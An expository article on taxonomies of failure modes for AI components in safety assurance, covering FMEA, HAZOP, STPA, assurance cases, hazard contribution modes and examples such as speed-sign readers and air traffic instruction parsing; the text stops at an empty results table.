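# Taxonomies of AI failure modes for the assurance of complex systems

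## Failure modes, hazards and assurance cases

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component or function can fail to do what its system requires. A valve, for instance, can stick shut, stick open or leak. Engineers list the failure modes of the parts they use because it is hard to design against a failure that nobody has thought of. A taxonomy of failure modes sorts such a list into categories. Researchers have built many taxonomies for AI components. An AI component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images.

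Among engineers, these taxonomies are most useful to those who must show a regulator or their own management that a system with an AI component is safe enough to run. These engineers use terms and methods developed for pumps, aircraft and conventional software, many but not all of which also apply to AI.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the account of failure that later work on AI components still uses. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its user departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

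Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. The resulting error may spread through the system, or it may vanish, for instance when a program overwrites a bad value before using it. A failure occurs only if the error reaches the boundary where the user receives the service. The failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it, so the chain then starts again one level up.

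A relief valve on a tank of compressed gas should open when the pressure gets too high. If the valve's stem is corroded, the corrosion is the fault, and it makes no difference while the pressure stays normal. When the pressure passes the limit, the valve stays closed (the error) and releases no gas (the failure).

Reliability engineers use different terms to divide up the same events. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) distinguishes the cause of a failure, its mode (how people observe it), and its effects, which the analyst traces at three levels. Safety engineers add the terms "hazard" and "harm".

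| Term | Meaning | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What brings the failure mode about | Corrosion on the valve stem |
| Failure mode | The way in which the part fails | The valve stays shut when it should open |
| Local effect | Consequence for the part itself | No gas leaves through the valve |
| Next higher effect | Consequence for the assembly around it | The tank's pressure keeps rising |
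| End effect | Consequence for the whole system | The plant is running with a tank above its rated pressure |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm | The same overpressured state |
| Harm | Injury or damage | The tank bursts and injures someone |

The end effect and the hazard coincide here, but they don't have to. A valve that sticks on an out-of-service tank has failed without creating a hazard, while fitting a bigger pump than the valve can handle creates a hazard even though every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions, so they treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. They also separate the hazard from the loss, because designers control only the hazard. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can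 prevent a release of radioactive material, but they can't control the wind direction, which affects whether a release leads to a loss.

### FMEA and HAZOP

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst chooses a level of detail and lists the items at that level. For each item, the analyst records how it could fail, the likely causes, the effects at each higher level, how a crew would notice, and how severe the worst outcome would be. Before this analysis begins, the Department of Defense requires the contractor to define failure of the item in terms of performance limits for each specified output. This is easy for a relief valve, which has failed if it is still shut at a specified pressure. The document that sets this requirement excludes software from its scope.

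In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team starts from the design's intended behaviour and imagines departures from it. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes the procedure. The team splits the design into parts, names the properties of each part (a flow, a pressure, a signal), and applies a fixed set of guide words to each property. The basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing. Applied to the flow through the relief valve, "no" gives the stuck valve, "less" gives a partial blockage, and "late" gives a valve that opens only after the tank has passed its rating. The team skips combinations that make no sense and looks for the causes and consequences of the rest.

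IEC notes that the study is only as good as the design description the team works from, including its statement of what each part should do.

### Complex systems and STPA

Analysts use FMEA and HAZOP to look for departures from a system's design. Leveson and Thomas argue that many modern accidents involve no such departure. Their best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its software had to shut off the descent engines at the moment of landing, which sensors on the legs would report. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, so the software shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

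Another of their cases involves human operators. A Tupolev aircraft landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy without a signal from those switches, because reversers are dangerous in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which is correct once the reversers are open. With the reversers still stowed, the power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

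For assurance, a complex system is one with many interacting parts, including people, that behaves in ways no part shows alone. An engineer can find an object's weight by adding up the weights of its pieces. Leveson and Thomas point out that this approach works only for properties where the pieces act the same in isolation as they do together, without feedback loops between them. They count safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts fit together, so combining separate analyses of the components can miss it.

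System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is their alternative, and it has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Human operators appear in the diagram alongside the machines.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
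4. Work out why the unsafe command might occur, or why a safe command might go unexecuted.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies this scheme to the lander and derives the accident without assuming that anything broke. The command "disable thrusters" is unsafe while the craft is in the air. The controller could still issue it then if its record of the situation wrongly showed the craft on the ground, which could happen if the legs vibrated as they unfolded.

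Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others did and more, at lower cost. They teach the method, and the support they cite is a set of presentations at MIT workshops devoted to it, so their claim deserves some discount and is weaker evidence than the accidents themselves.

Whether "nothing failed" in them depends on the definition of failure. The lander's software met its written requirements. Avižienis and colleagues, however, judge failure against the function a system is meant to perform, so a service can comply with its specification and still be a failure, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They accept that this makes failures "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise some of them only by their consequences. The choice of definition is mostly a verbal matter for the lander, since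 everyone can see what its requirements left out, but it matters much more for a component that never had a full set of requirements.

### The assurance case

The results of these analyses feed into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe (or has some other property) for a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, who take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, stress that the argument has to explain how the evidence supports the claim, which a collection of test reports alone does not do.

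For the gas tank, the top claim might be that the tank is acceptably safe to run in this plant, with this gas, up to a stated filling rate. Three claims could support it:

- The analysts have found the credible ways in which the tank could go over pressure. The evidence is the HAZOP minutes and the FMEA worksheets.
- The relief valve opens at its set pressure and lets gas out faster than the pump can put it in. The evidence is the sizing calculation and bench tests on valves of the same type and age.
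- If the valve sticks, an operator will notice and stop the pump in time. The evidence is a test of the alarm and a series of timed drills.

A taxonomy of failure modes mainly supports the claim that analysts have found the credible ways a system can fail. If they overlooked one, later steps in the argument are unlikely to reveal it. The claim about the operator is the weakest, because a drill in which people are waiting for an alarm is poor evidence of how operators will respond on a quiet night shift. Such claims become common once a system relies on a person to catch an AI component's mistakes.

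Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, defines the notation in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes two ways to build a diagram. Engineers can start from the top claim and divide it until each piece is small enough for evidence to support, or start from the evidence they have and build upwards.

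The argument applies only under the conditions stated in the top claim, which include the gas and the filling rate. For automated vehicles and many other systems with AI components, engineers call the conditions under which the system should work its operational design domain. A lane-keeping function's domain might be dry motorways in daylight, and evidence from those roads would not support a claim about snow.

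### What changes with AI components

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines which software requirements in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, still make sense for machine learning. It identifies two obstacles.

One problem is the lack of a complete specification. The standard assumes that engineers can state everything a component must do and then check each stage of the design against that specification. But nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like. People recognise pedestrians partly by rules and partly from examples, and developers use machine learning for this kind of task because rules alone are not enough. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) say in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that if someone could write the specification, the project might not need machine learning.

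Salay and Czarnecki give several reasons not to treat the training data as the specification. A specification covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a training set is a finite sample that is not guaranteed to be representative. Dangerous cases are often rare, so even a representative sample contains few of them. The world can also change after release, so that the data no longer represents it. And training does not count as verification, because it fits the model to the same examples that would have to be used to check it.

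The other obstacle is that people cannot read the learned logic. A reviewer can find mistakes in ordinary code by reading it line by line, but a neural network encodes its logic in a great many numerical weights that are individually meaningless to the reviewer.

Salay and Czarnecki put numbers on the damage. For each of the standard's four levels of required rigour, they calculated the share of its recommended verification or testing methods that survive:

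S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still applies and 0 if it does not, and R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at level a and 2 if it highly recommends it. Averaged over the four levels, a component with readable logic but no specification keeps 0.50 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods. A component with a specification but unreadable logic keeps 0.26 of the verification methods and 0.97 of the testing methods. The scores rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of which methods still apply, and they do not measure how safe a component is. The two researchers also give no score for a component with neither a specification nor readable logic, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. They think partial specifications can make up for some of the loss.

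The same two obstacles affect the hazard analyses. FMEA needs limits that define "failed". A detector might lose a pedestrian for one video frame in thirty, or find a person behind a parked van half a second later than a human driver would. Somebody has to decide whether these count as failures, and the decision will shape every worksheet that follows. HAZOP has the same problem with its statement of design intent. STPA handles this better at first, because it starts from losses and the analyst can call a command unsafe without a component specification. The difficulty comes at the fourth step, when the analyst must explain why a learned controller would issue that command.

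In machine learning, "error" usually means the gap between an output and a reference value, such as the label on a test image. Smith and colleagues point out that Avižienis and colleagues instead define it as a deviation from the state the system ought to be in. An output can have a small error in the machine-learning sense and still help to produce a hazard, so Smith and colleagues propose a separate category, the hazard contribution mode. For cars, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 already covers harm from a function that works as built but whose sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation.

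### Questions to ask of any taxonomy

What counts as failure in an AI component is partly a matter of decision, and researchers have decided differently, so their taxonomies do not match. Before using a taxonomy, an engineer should check whether it classifies single outputs, functions, causes, exchanges between a person and a machine, or whole incidents. Counts of failed outputs cannot be meaningfully added to counts of incidents.

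Taxonomies also differ in the properties they use to classify failures. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) review several in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*. Scott and Yampolskiy classify AI failures by consequences, agency, preventability and the stage of the product's life at which the failure enters. Kumar and colleagues separate intentional failures, which attackers induce, from unintentional ones. Both schemes could classify the same failure to detect a pedestrian, but under unrelated labels.

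The evidence behind the categories varies just as much. Some authors derive them from a model of how functions work, and others from accident records. Campean and colleagues derived theirs from an existing automotive list and some theory, then tried them on one feature, a cruise control that reads traffic signs. This trial shows that the categories are usable, but one feature is not enough to show that they are complete.

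The choice of taxonomy also depends on who will use it. Campean and colleagues prefer categories built around functions because a design team can apply them before anyone has chosen the sensors or the model. For an accident investigator, who works after the design is fixed and the harm has happened, a list of ways a function might depart from its intent is only a starting point for finding out why it did.

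## Classifying by how the output departs from the intended function

One way to sort failures is to compare what a function delivers with what it should deliver. The *FMEA Handbook* (2019), written jointly by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the US and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), lists seven function failure modes of this kind. The table illustrates them with the pump that fills the gas tank. Campean and colleagues based their extension for AI components on this list because the car industry already uses it widely.

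| Failure mode | Meaning | A pump that should deliver 10 kg of gas an hour on command |
|---|---|---|
| No function | The function is absent or stops suddenly | Delivers nothing |
| Partial function | Performance falls short | Delivers 6 kg an hour |
| Degraded function | Performance declines over time | Delivers 10 kg an hour in January and 7 kg in June |
| Intermittent function | The function stops and starts at random | Cuts out and restarts |
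| Unintended function | The function acts without a command or at the wrong time | Starts when nobody has switched it on |
| Exceeding function | Performance goes above the acceptable limit | Delivers 14 kg an hour |
| Delayed function | The function acts after the intended interval | Starts a minute after the command |

"Exceeding" and "delayed" are new in the 2019 edition, and the handbook does not present the list as complete.

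A team can apply these modes before a design exists because they don't refer to components such as motors, seals or bearings. By contrast, an engineer has to know what a part is made of to sort its failures by fracture, wear and corrosion. The team still needs a number for the function, such as 10 kg an hour, because it expresses each failure in the same unit. It can leave the search for causes until there is a design.

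To keep the failures of neighbouring functions separate, the analyst records a bad input as a failure of the function that supplied it. For example, if a camera sends a black image and the software finds no road sign in it, only the camera has failed.

### Adapting the list to categories

The pump's output is a quantity, but many AI components produce a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Campean and colleagues adapt the list to both kinds of output. They describe a function as a change of state, in which objects enter with certain measurable attributes, including time, and leave with others. The analyst identifies whether each output attribute is measured by a continuous or a categorical variable. Flows of energy and material are mostly continuous, and flows of information are mostly categorical, at least in a high-level analysis. The analyst also notes whether a failure affects one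 or a few outputs or persists through the whole sequence, because a driving function repeats its cycle of sensing, planning and acting for as long as the car moves.

They drop "degraded" and "exceeding" for categorical outputs because a label is either right or wrong, and cannot be weak or excessive in the way a flow of gas can. They classify wrong labels as "partial function".

Campean and colleagues also add an eighth mode, "early function", which they expect to reduce variation in how teams classify events and to remind engineers that a function can act too soon. With only the original seven, an engineer would have to record a label that came too soon as "unintended". A continuous value that came too soon would be "intermittent" if it briefly raised the level of operation, or "unintended" if nothing should have been running. Different teams could easily classify the same event differently.

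Finally, they compare their modes for categorical outputs with the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, in which a service can fail in its content, its timing or both:

| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
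| None | No function | No function | No function |

The grid's cells for early outputs still offer "unintended" as well as "early", so two teams could still disagree. "Delayed function" does not appear in the grid, although it is one of the original seven and Campean and colleagues use it in their worked example. A wrong label also changes from "partial" to "unintended" when it comes late, which an analyst would be unlikely to guess from the names.

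Dropping the "degraded" mode makes sense for a single output label, but less so for a long series of labels. Suppose a sign reader misreads 1 sign in 100 at launch and 1 in 30 after two years, perhaps because the signs have changed since it was trained. It has degraded in the handbook's sense, though no single output shows this. An engineer can keep the mode by applying it to the error rate, which is a continuous variable.

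### Reading speed-limit signs

Campean and colleagues tried their modes on a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the limits it reads from signs. Some manufacturers already sell this feature, and the researchers report two common complaints about it: the car brakes harshly after detecting a limit that is too low, or it misses a sign and exceeds the legal limit.

They analyse the feature as if it were a new proposal. An AI module takes camera images and outputs a speed limit and the distance to where that limit begins. The speed limit is categorical, because each country has a fixed set of limits, while the distance is continuous. The module has to finish with one image before the next arrives, so its processing time, though not an output, shows whether a result is early or late.

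The table applies their rules to a car 80 metres from a 50 km/h sign. The entries are illustrations.

| Failure mode | Sign value | Distance | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No function | Reports no limit | Reports no distance | – |
| Partial | Reports 60 | Reports 50 metres | – |
| Degraded | Does not apply | Reports less accurate distances each month | – |
| Intermittent | Reports 50 in some images and nothing in others | Loses and regains the distance | – |
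| Unintended | Reports a limit where there is no sign | Reports a distance to a sign that is not there | – |
| Exceeding | Does not apply | Reports 120 metres | – |
| Early | Applies, judged by processing time | Applies, judged by processing time | Result comes before the cruise control expects it |
| Delayed | Applies, judged by processing time | Applies, judged by processing time | Result comes after the next image |

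Campean and colleagues treat the sign value and the distance as independent, because the module can misread a sign and still estimate its distance correctly. They add that if the two kinds of failure are correlated, the analysis has to account for it. Correlation seems likely in practice, since both outputs come from the same images and glare could spoil both at once.

The team then traces the effects of the modes. Campean and colleagues expect most of the modes to have effects critical to safety or legal compliance. The team would mark those modes and track them through the rest of the design. Once the module has an internal structure, the team repeats the analysis one level down. For example, a detection step that misses the sign could explain why the module reports no limit.

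Owners' documentation shows that some of these failures occur in cars on the road. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* warns that the display may show a speed limit higher or lower than the real one, or a sign that does not exist. It lists faded, bent and snow-covered signs among the difficult cases.

### How wrong and how late

Honda's warning distinguishes limits that are too high from limits that are too low, but the extended taxonomy does not. The car may brake hard in fast motorway traffic if the module reads 120 as 20, but may go only slightly too fast if it reads 50 as 60. Both errors are "partial function", so an analyst who writes one worksheet row for that mode has to give them the same severity rating or add a distinction between them.

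The trouble comes from dividing all variables into continuous and categorical. Speed limits come from a fixed set, but unlike "stop" and "no entry", they are ordered numbers. An analyst can therefore record whether the reading was too high or too low, and by how much. A few bands of error would separate the dangerous misreadings from the minor ones without listing every possible confusion, of which a country with ten limits has 90. The bands would not bring consequences into the definition of the failure mode, because km/h is the unit of the function itself.

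Researchers have already made such distinctions for ordinary software. Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, collected failure modes from eight earlier publications. They kept those that describe how a software function fails and rejected those that describe why it fails or what happens next. Memory-address errors went out as causes, for example, and crashes as effects on the whole program. The result is a list of 29 modes by their count, although their tables contain 28. The list has four groups:

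- Processing: the function omits a step, does the wrong thing or does something extra.
- Interaction: one function calls the wrong function next, or none at all.
- Timing: an output comes too early, too late, out of sequence or at the wrong rate.
- Value: an output is missing, wrong, out of range, frozen or imprecise, or a check accepts a wrong value or rejects a correct one.

They divide "incorrect value" into too high, too low, opposite and zero, and let the analyst grade errors by size. Their test case was a display that helps operators keep an underwater robot from hitting things. They recorded orientation errors of 15 and 30 degrees as separate failure modes because they could carry different risks. The "frozen value" mode would also be useful for the sign reader, which might keep reporting a limit of 50 long after it has ended.

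Thieme and colleagues call this detailed process time-consuming and suggest a software tool to help. Their display program has only about 1,000 lines of code, but a developer and a risk analyst from the research team identified 36 failure modes for its data-fetching function alone. The program has no AI component, and Campean and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had tested the list on AI systems.

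In the content and timing grid, a correct label that comes late counts as "intermittent function" if the rest of the system can compensate for the delay, and as "no function" if the delay is significant. To choose between them, the analyst has to know the delay's effect on the car. Campean and colleagues themselves object to this. They argue that FMEA keeps failure modes and effects separate because considering both at once can bias the judgement of effects. They want the specification to set a target time and grade delays, so that the analyst only has to look up the grade.

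This still requires a judgement about consequences, but makes it earlier and more visible. The grading also has to depend on the situation. In one second, a car covers about 36 metres at 130 km/h and about 8 metres at 30 km/h, so the same delay might be harmless in a town but leave too little room to slow down on a motorway. Thieme and colleagues avoid part of the problem by recording how late a request is. Their worksheet has separate entries for a request that comes too late and one that comes 500 milliseconds too late, and neither entry depends on the outcome.

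### HAZOP guide words for perception

HAZOP guide words offer another way to list departures from intent, and several resemble the seven modes. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted them to software that interprets images from a vehicle's cameras. They applied the guide words where this software passes its picture of the surroundings to the software that decides what to do. The decision software has no other source to check that picture against, so it can make a correct decision from wrong information.

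They drop "before" and "after", because the order in which the system found the objects does not matter to them, and they add "intermittent". This leaves ten guide words:

| Guide word | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant object |
| More | Reports more objects than are relevant |
| Less | Reports fewer objects than are relevant |
| As well as | Reports an object that is not there |
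| Part of | Misses an object that is there |
| Other than | Gives an object the wrong class |
| Reverse | Gets a sign or direction the wrong way round, such as a pedestrian moving towards the car instead of away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires, which may trigger a needless response |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | Finds and loses an object, or keeps changing its class |

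They illustrate several of the words with real systems. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). Their most serious example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle hit in Tempe, Arizona. The system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is a "late" deviation. Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of her, which is an "intermittent" one.

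The changes of class did so much damage because another part of the software was designed to discard the record of an object's movement whenever the object was reclassified. As a result, the system at one point predicted that Herzberg would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. An analyst who knew only that the label was unstable would have had trouble judging the danger. Molloy and McDermid accept this limit, saying that many deviations are harmless and that analysts need to know the design and the driving situation to find the harmful ones. Their worksheets therefore record a situation for each deviation. For example, if the system takes another surface for road "as well as" the road itself, the car may drive onto the hard shoulder of a motorway or the pavement in a town. An output that is accurate but dangerous would not prompt an entry.

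Even an absurd combination can be useful. Applying "reverse" to the distance of the vehicle in front places that vehicle behind a sensor that only looks forwards. Molloy and McDermid use this to derive a requirement to detect and reject impossible values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to such values.

"No", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" overlap considerably. Molloy and McDermid concede that experience might reduce them to false positives and false negatives, although "more" and "less" could still help when the system miscounts objects of one kind. The overlap does little harm beyond taking extra time when engineers are looking for problems, because a second word may prompt an idea that the first did not. It does more harm when they count failures by category, since one missed pedestrian could fall under "no", "less" or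 "part of".

### Guide words inside the AI component

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) apply guide words at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the AI component, and the inside of the trained model. Some words take on new meanings at the lower levels. For example, "less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, becomes too little data. They also introduce new words, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

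Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and park itself there, with a neural network that locates objects in its camera images. The analysis can follow one problem through all three levels:

1. At the system level, the vehicle might fail to turn when it meets an obstacle. One possible cause is that the network misclassifies the obstacle, but nothing at this level explains why it would.
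2. At the development level, the team applies "wrong" to the step in which people label the training images. Wrong labels can lower the network's accuracy, so the team proposes a check on the labels.
3. Inside the model, the team applies "wrong" to the layers that extract features from an image. An unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image could lose information, and the remedy is to change that layer or ask whether the network needs it.

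Qi and colleagues call the problems found at the lower levels "latent hazards" because a bad label harms nobody until the vehicle acts on the network's output. They assume problems are easier to fix at a higher level, so a team can skip analyzing the inside of the model if it has already dealt with every hazard at the levels above.

The lower levels help explain a failure, but they don't classify how an output departs from its intended function. A wrong label in the training data, for example, is a cause of failure. The same guide word can therefore refer to a wrong output in one worksheet and to a mistake made months earlier in another.

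Qi and colleagues use shared guide words to connect the levels. If "no action" appears for the vehicle and "no localisation" appears at a lower level, the analyst should consider whether one leads to the other. They admit that choosing guide words is "quite subjective" and that the links work only when analysts happen to choose identical words. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causal links. Its probabilities are illustrative, and experts would have to supply real ones.

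### Applications in 2025 and 2026

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, including Campean, 2025) reviews the use of AI to carry out FMEA, which engineers now do largely by hand. The extended failure modes could help automate this work. Campean and colleagues argued in 2024 that a digital model of a system already records the data type of each output, so software could use the model to work out which failure modes apply.

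*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that groups failures by where they originate, such as data, models, tools or people. Its "data" group includes missing values and mislabelled examples, any of which might make the sign reader report 60 or report nothing. Grouping by origin helps a team decide what to repair, but the team can't use most of the groups until it has a working design or has at least chosen a technology.

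*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises to test whether decision-makers understand the AI system they are approving. In one exercise, they spend 90 minutes without automated help using the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument, that nobody has recorded.

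*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent application, analyses a prototype robot for breast screening. Its two arms hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for an X-ray, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. The robot estimates the patient's posture from thermal sensors, and a radiographer supervises it.

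The team drew the procedure as a diagram of actions and decisions and applied five guide words to each step: "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". The guide words come from a version of HAZOP for computer systems. Timing problems stood out in the steps where the patient, the radiographer and the robot have to coordinate closely, such as positioning the arms and taking the X-ray. Wrong values often came from configuration, calibration or badly chosen thresholds.

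Stefanakos and colleagues found that the guide words "early" and "late" added nothing for purely logical decisions. If the robot checks the patient's posture before the patient is still, it assesses the wrong moment, and the result is a wrong or missing decision, which the other guide words already cover. This finding is compatible with the decision of Campean and colleagues to add "early function" for categorical outputs, because an output such as a speed limit can be correct and still reach the cruise control too soon.

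The analysis also changed the robot's requirements. Originally, the robot had to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second. In the revised version, it carries out a command only after it has finished starting up, the posture is valid and the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies from then on.

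## Classifying by contribution to a hazard and by harm

Smith and colleagues define hazard contribution modes, which classify a component's output by how it contributes to a hazard, whether or not the component has failed. These modes include accurate outputs that steer a car into the wrong lane, which analysts can overlook if they look only for departures from intent.

### Four hazard contribution modes

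Smith and colleagues classify a hazardous output by whether the developers had reason to expect it and whether it was accurate. Performance is expected if the component does at least as well in operation as it did in pre-release validation testing. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated the behaviour and validation did not reveal it. An output is accurate if it is close enough to a reference value, usually the true answer. In reinforcement learning, where a component learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, there may be no true answer, so the reference is the action with the highest reward.

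Combining the two distinctions gives four modes. Smith and colleagues illustrate each with a hypothetical case:

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A lane-keeping function correctly measures the distance to lane markings, but road workers have removed those markings. The car may drift into the next lane. | Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is. A correction meant to keep the car in its lane takes it out. |
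| Unexpected performance | A drone meets another aircraft head-on and banks left, an action that its training rewarded. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so they may collide. | A pedestrian detector with good average test results misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background. The car does not brake. |

Expected and unexpected modes can have the same effects, but they need different remedies. Developers can largely prevent expected modes by including the hazardous conditions in the training data, penalising the failures during training and testing for them. For unexpected modes, developers don't know which conditions to include, so they have to rely more on safeguards in the running system, such as a monitor that rejects unsafe outputs or a second, differently built component whose answers the system compares with those of the original.

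It can be hard to tell whether a case involves expected or unexpected performance. Smith and colleagues say that expected, accurate outputs can become hazardous when developers leave a known danger, such as roadworks, out of the training and test data. But validation would then not reveal the behaviour, and they describe unexpected performance in the same way. They accept that the causes overlap. One way to decide is to check whether the hazard analysis had already listed the condition. The label would then depend partly on what the team knew, so two companies could assign identical outputs to different modes.

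### Three limits on one output

Smith and colleagues compare the size of an error with three limits. An output is inaccurate if its error exceeds the accuracy bound, and the component has failed if the error exceeds the requirement. The requirement is usually looser than the accuracy bound, so an output can be inaccurate but still acceptable. An error that exceeds the safety threshold can make the system unsafe.

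Suppose a parking function estimates the distance to a kerb. An estimate is accurate if it is within 10 cm of the true distance and acceptable if it is within 30 cm. It is unsafe if it is more than 5 cm too large, because the car may hit the kerb.

| Error | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No hazard contribution |
| +8 cm | Yes | Yes | No | Accurate and hazardous |
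| −20 cm | No | Yes | Yes | No hazard contribution |
| +20 cm | No | Yes | No | Hazardous with error |
| +40 cm | No | No | No | Hazardous with error, and a failure |

Three of the five errors are unsafe, but an FMEA that defines failure by the requirement would include only the last. The −20 cm estimate is less accurate than the +8 cm one but is safe because it leaves the car farther from the kerb. An error of −40 cm would be a failure but would not contribute to hitting the kerb, although a car parked that far out might create a different hazard for passing traffic. Each hazard therefore needs its own safety threshold. To complete the classification, an analyst would also have to find out whether the hazardous errors were expected, which cannot be determined from their size.

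Engineers derive the safety threshold from limits on the whole system. If the car plans to stop 15 cm from the kerb and its steering can be off by 10 cm, the distance estimate can be at most 5 cm too large. Smith and colleagues do not cover how to calculate the threshold, and they place it arbitrarily in their diagram. They note that a single range of acceptable error is a simplification. A label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist" has no error in centimetres, so a classifier would need more complicated boundaries.

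### Why a stricter requirement is not always enough

Tightening the requirement is probably the right repair for the kerb example. If the requirement allowed overestimates of no more than 5 cm, the +8 and +20 cm errors would count as failures and an ordinary FMEA would include them. Avižienis and colleagues would place the original fault in the specification. The hazard contribution modes are useful because they expose the mismatch between the requirement and the hazard.

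This repair would not help with the removed lane markings. The function measures the distance to them correctly, so its error is close to zero and would fall within any limit. The team would have to measure the error against the edge of the lane the car should be in, instead of the markings in the image. The same output might then be wrong by a metre. Similarly, the drone's left turn is optimal only because the reward left out a rule of the air.

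Calling these outputs "accurate" is therefore debatable, since they are judged against a reference that the developers chose badly. The category is still useful, because the mistake can carry over into testing. If developers label test images or score test flights the same way as the training data, the dangerous outputs will count as correct and improve the test results.

Smith and colleagues intend the modes to supplement FMEA, and they sketch an argument pattern for using them in an assurance case. They describe the scheme as a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim that it is exhaustive. They also leave out interactions with other components, which can affect whether an error is safe. If worn parts increased the car's steering error from 10 cm to 13 cm, only 2 cm would remain for the distance estimate. The +3 cm error would then be unsafe, even though the AI component had not changed.

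### Scoring errors by their consequences

Analysts can also grade errors by what they might lead to. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) grades errors this way for language models that interpret air traffic control instructions. The team presented the work at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing (Voss, *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, 2026).

Controllers give pilots short spoken instructions, such as "climb to FL350 after RIVER". This means climbing to about 35,000 feet after passing a point called RIVER. A model that drops "after RIVER" keeps most of the words, but the instruction now allows the pilot to climb at once.

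Chang and colleagues tested whether models could extract the actions and details from 500 instructions from US and European traffic. Five controllers marked the correct answers. The researchers also asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss each kind of detail, and turned the ratings into weights. Call signs, runways and altitudes have a weight of 1.0, headings 0.8, conditions such as "after RIVER" 0.5, speeds 0.4, and the name of the controller to contact 0.2.

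With an ordinary weighted average, several minor details could make up for a wrong altitude. To prevent this, the researchers use a geometric average for each action:

S = exp( Σ w(i) · ln(m(i) + 0.00001) / Σ w(i) )

Here w(i) is the weight of detail i, and m(i) is 1 if the model recovered it exactly and 0 otherwise. The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action altogether, the score S is zero. Otherwise, S is approximately 10^(−5f), where f is the share of the total weight that belongs to details the model missed.

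In one example, a model gives flight level 250 instead of 240. The altitude has about a third of the total weight, so the weighted average is still 0.68, but S is only 0.02. In another, the model names the wrong controller. The controller has 8% of the weight, so the weighted average is 0.92, and S is 0.39.

The table compares S with F1, a standard measure that counts all kinds of detail equally and penalises both missed and invented details. The models had definitions of the categories but no worked examples.

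| Model | F1 | S |
|---|---|---|
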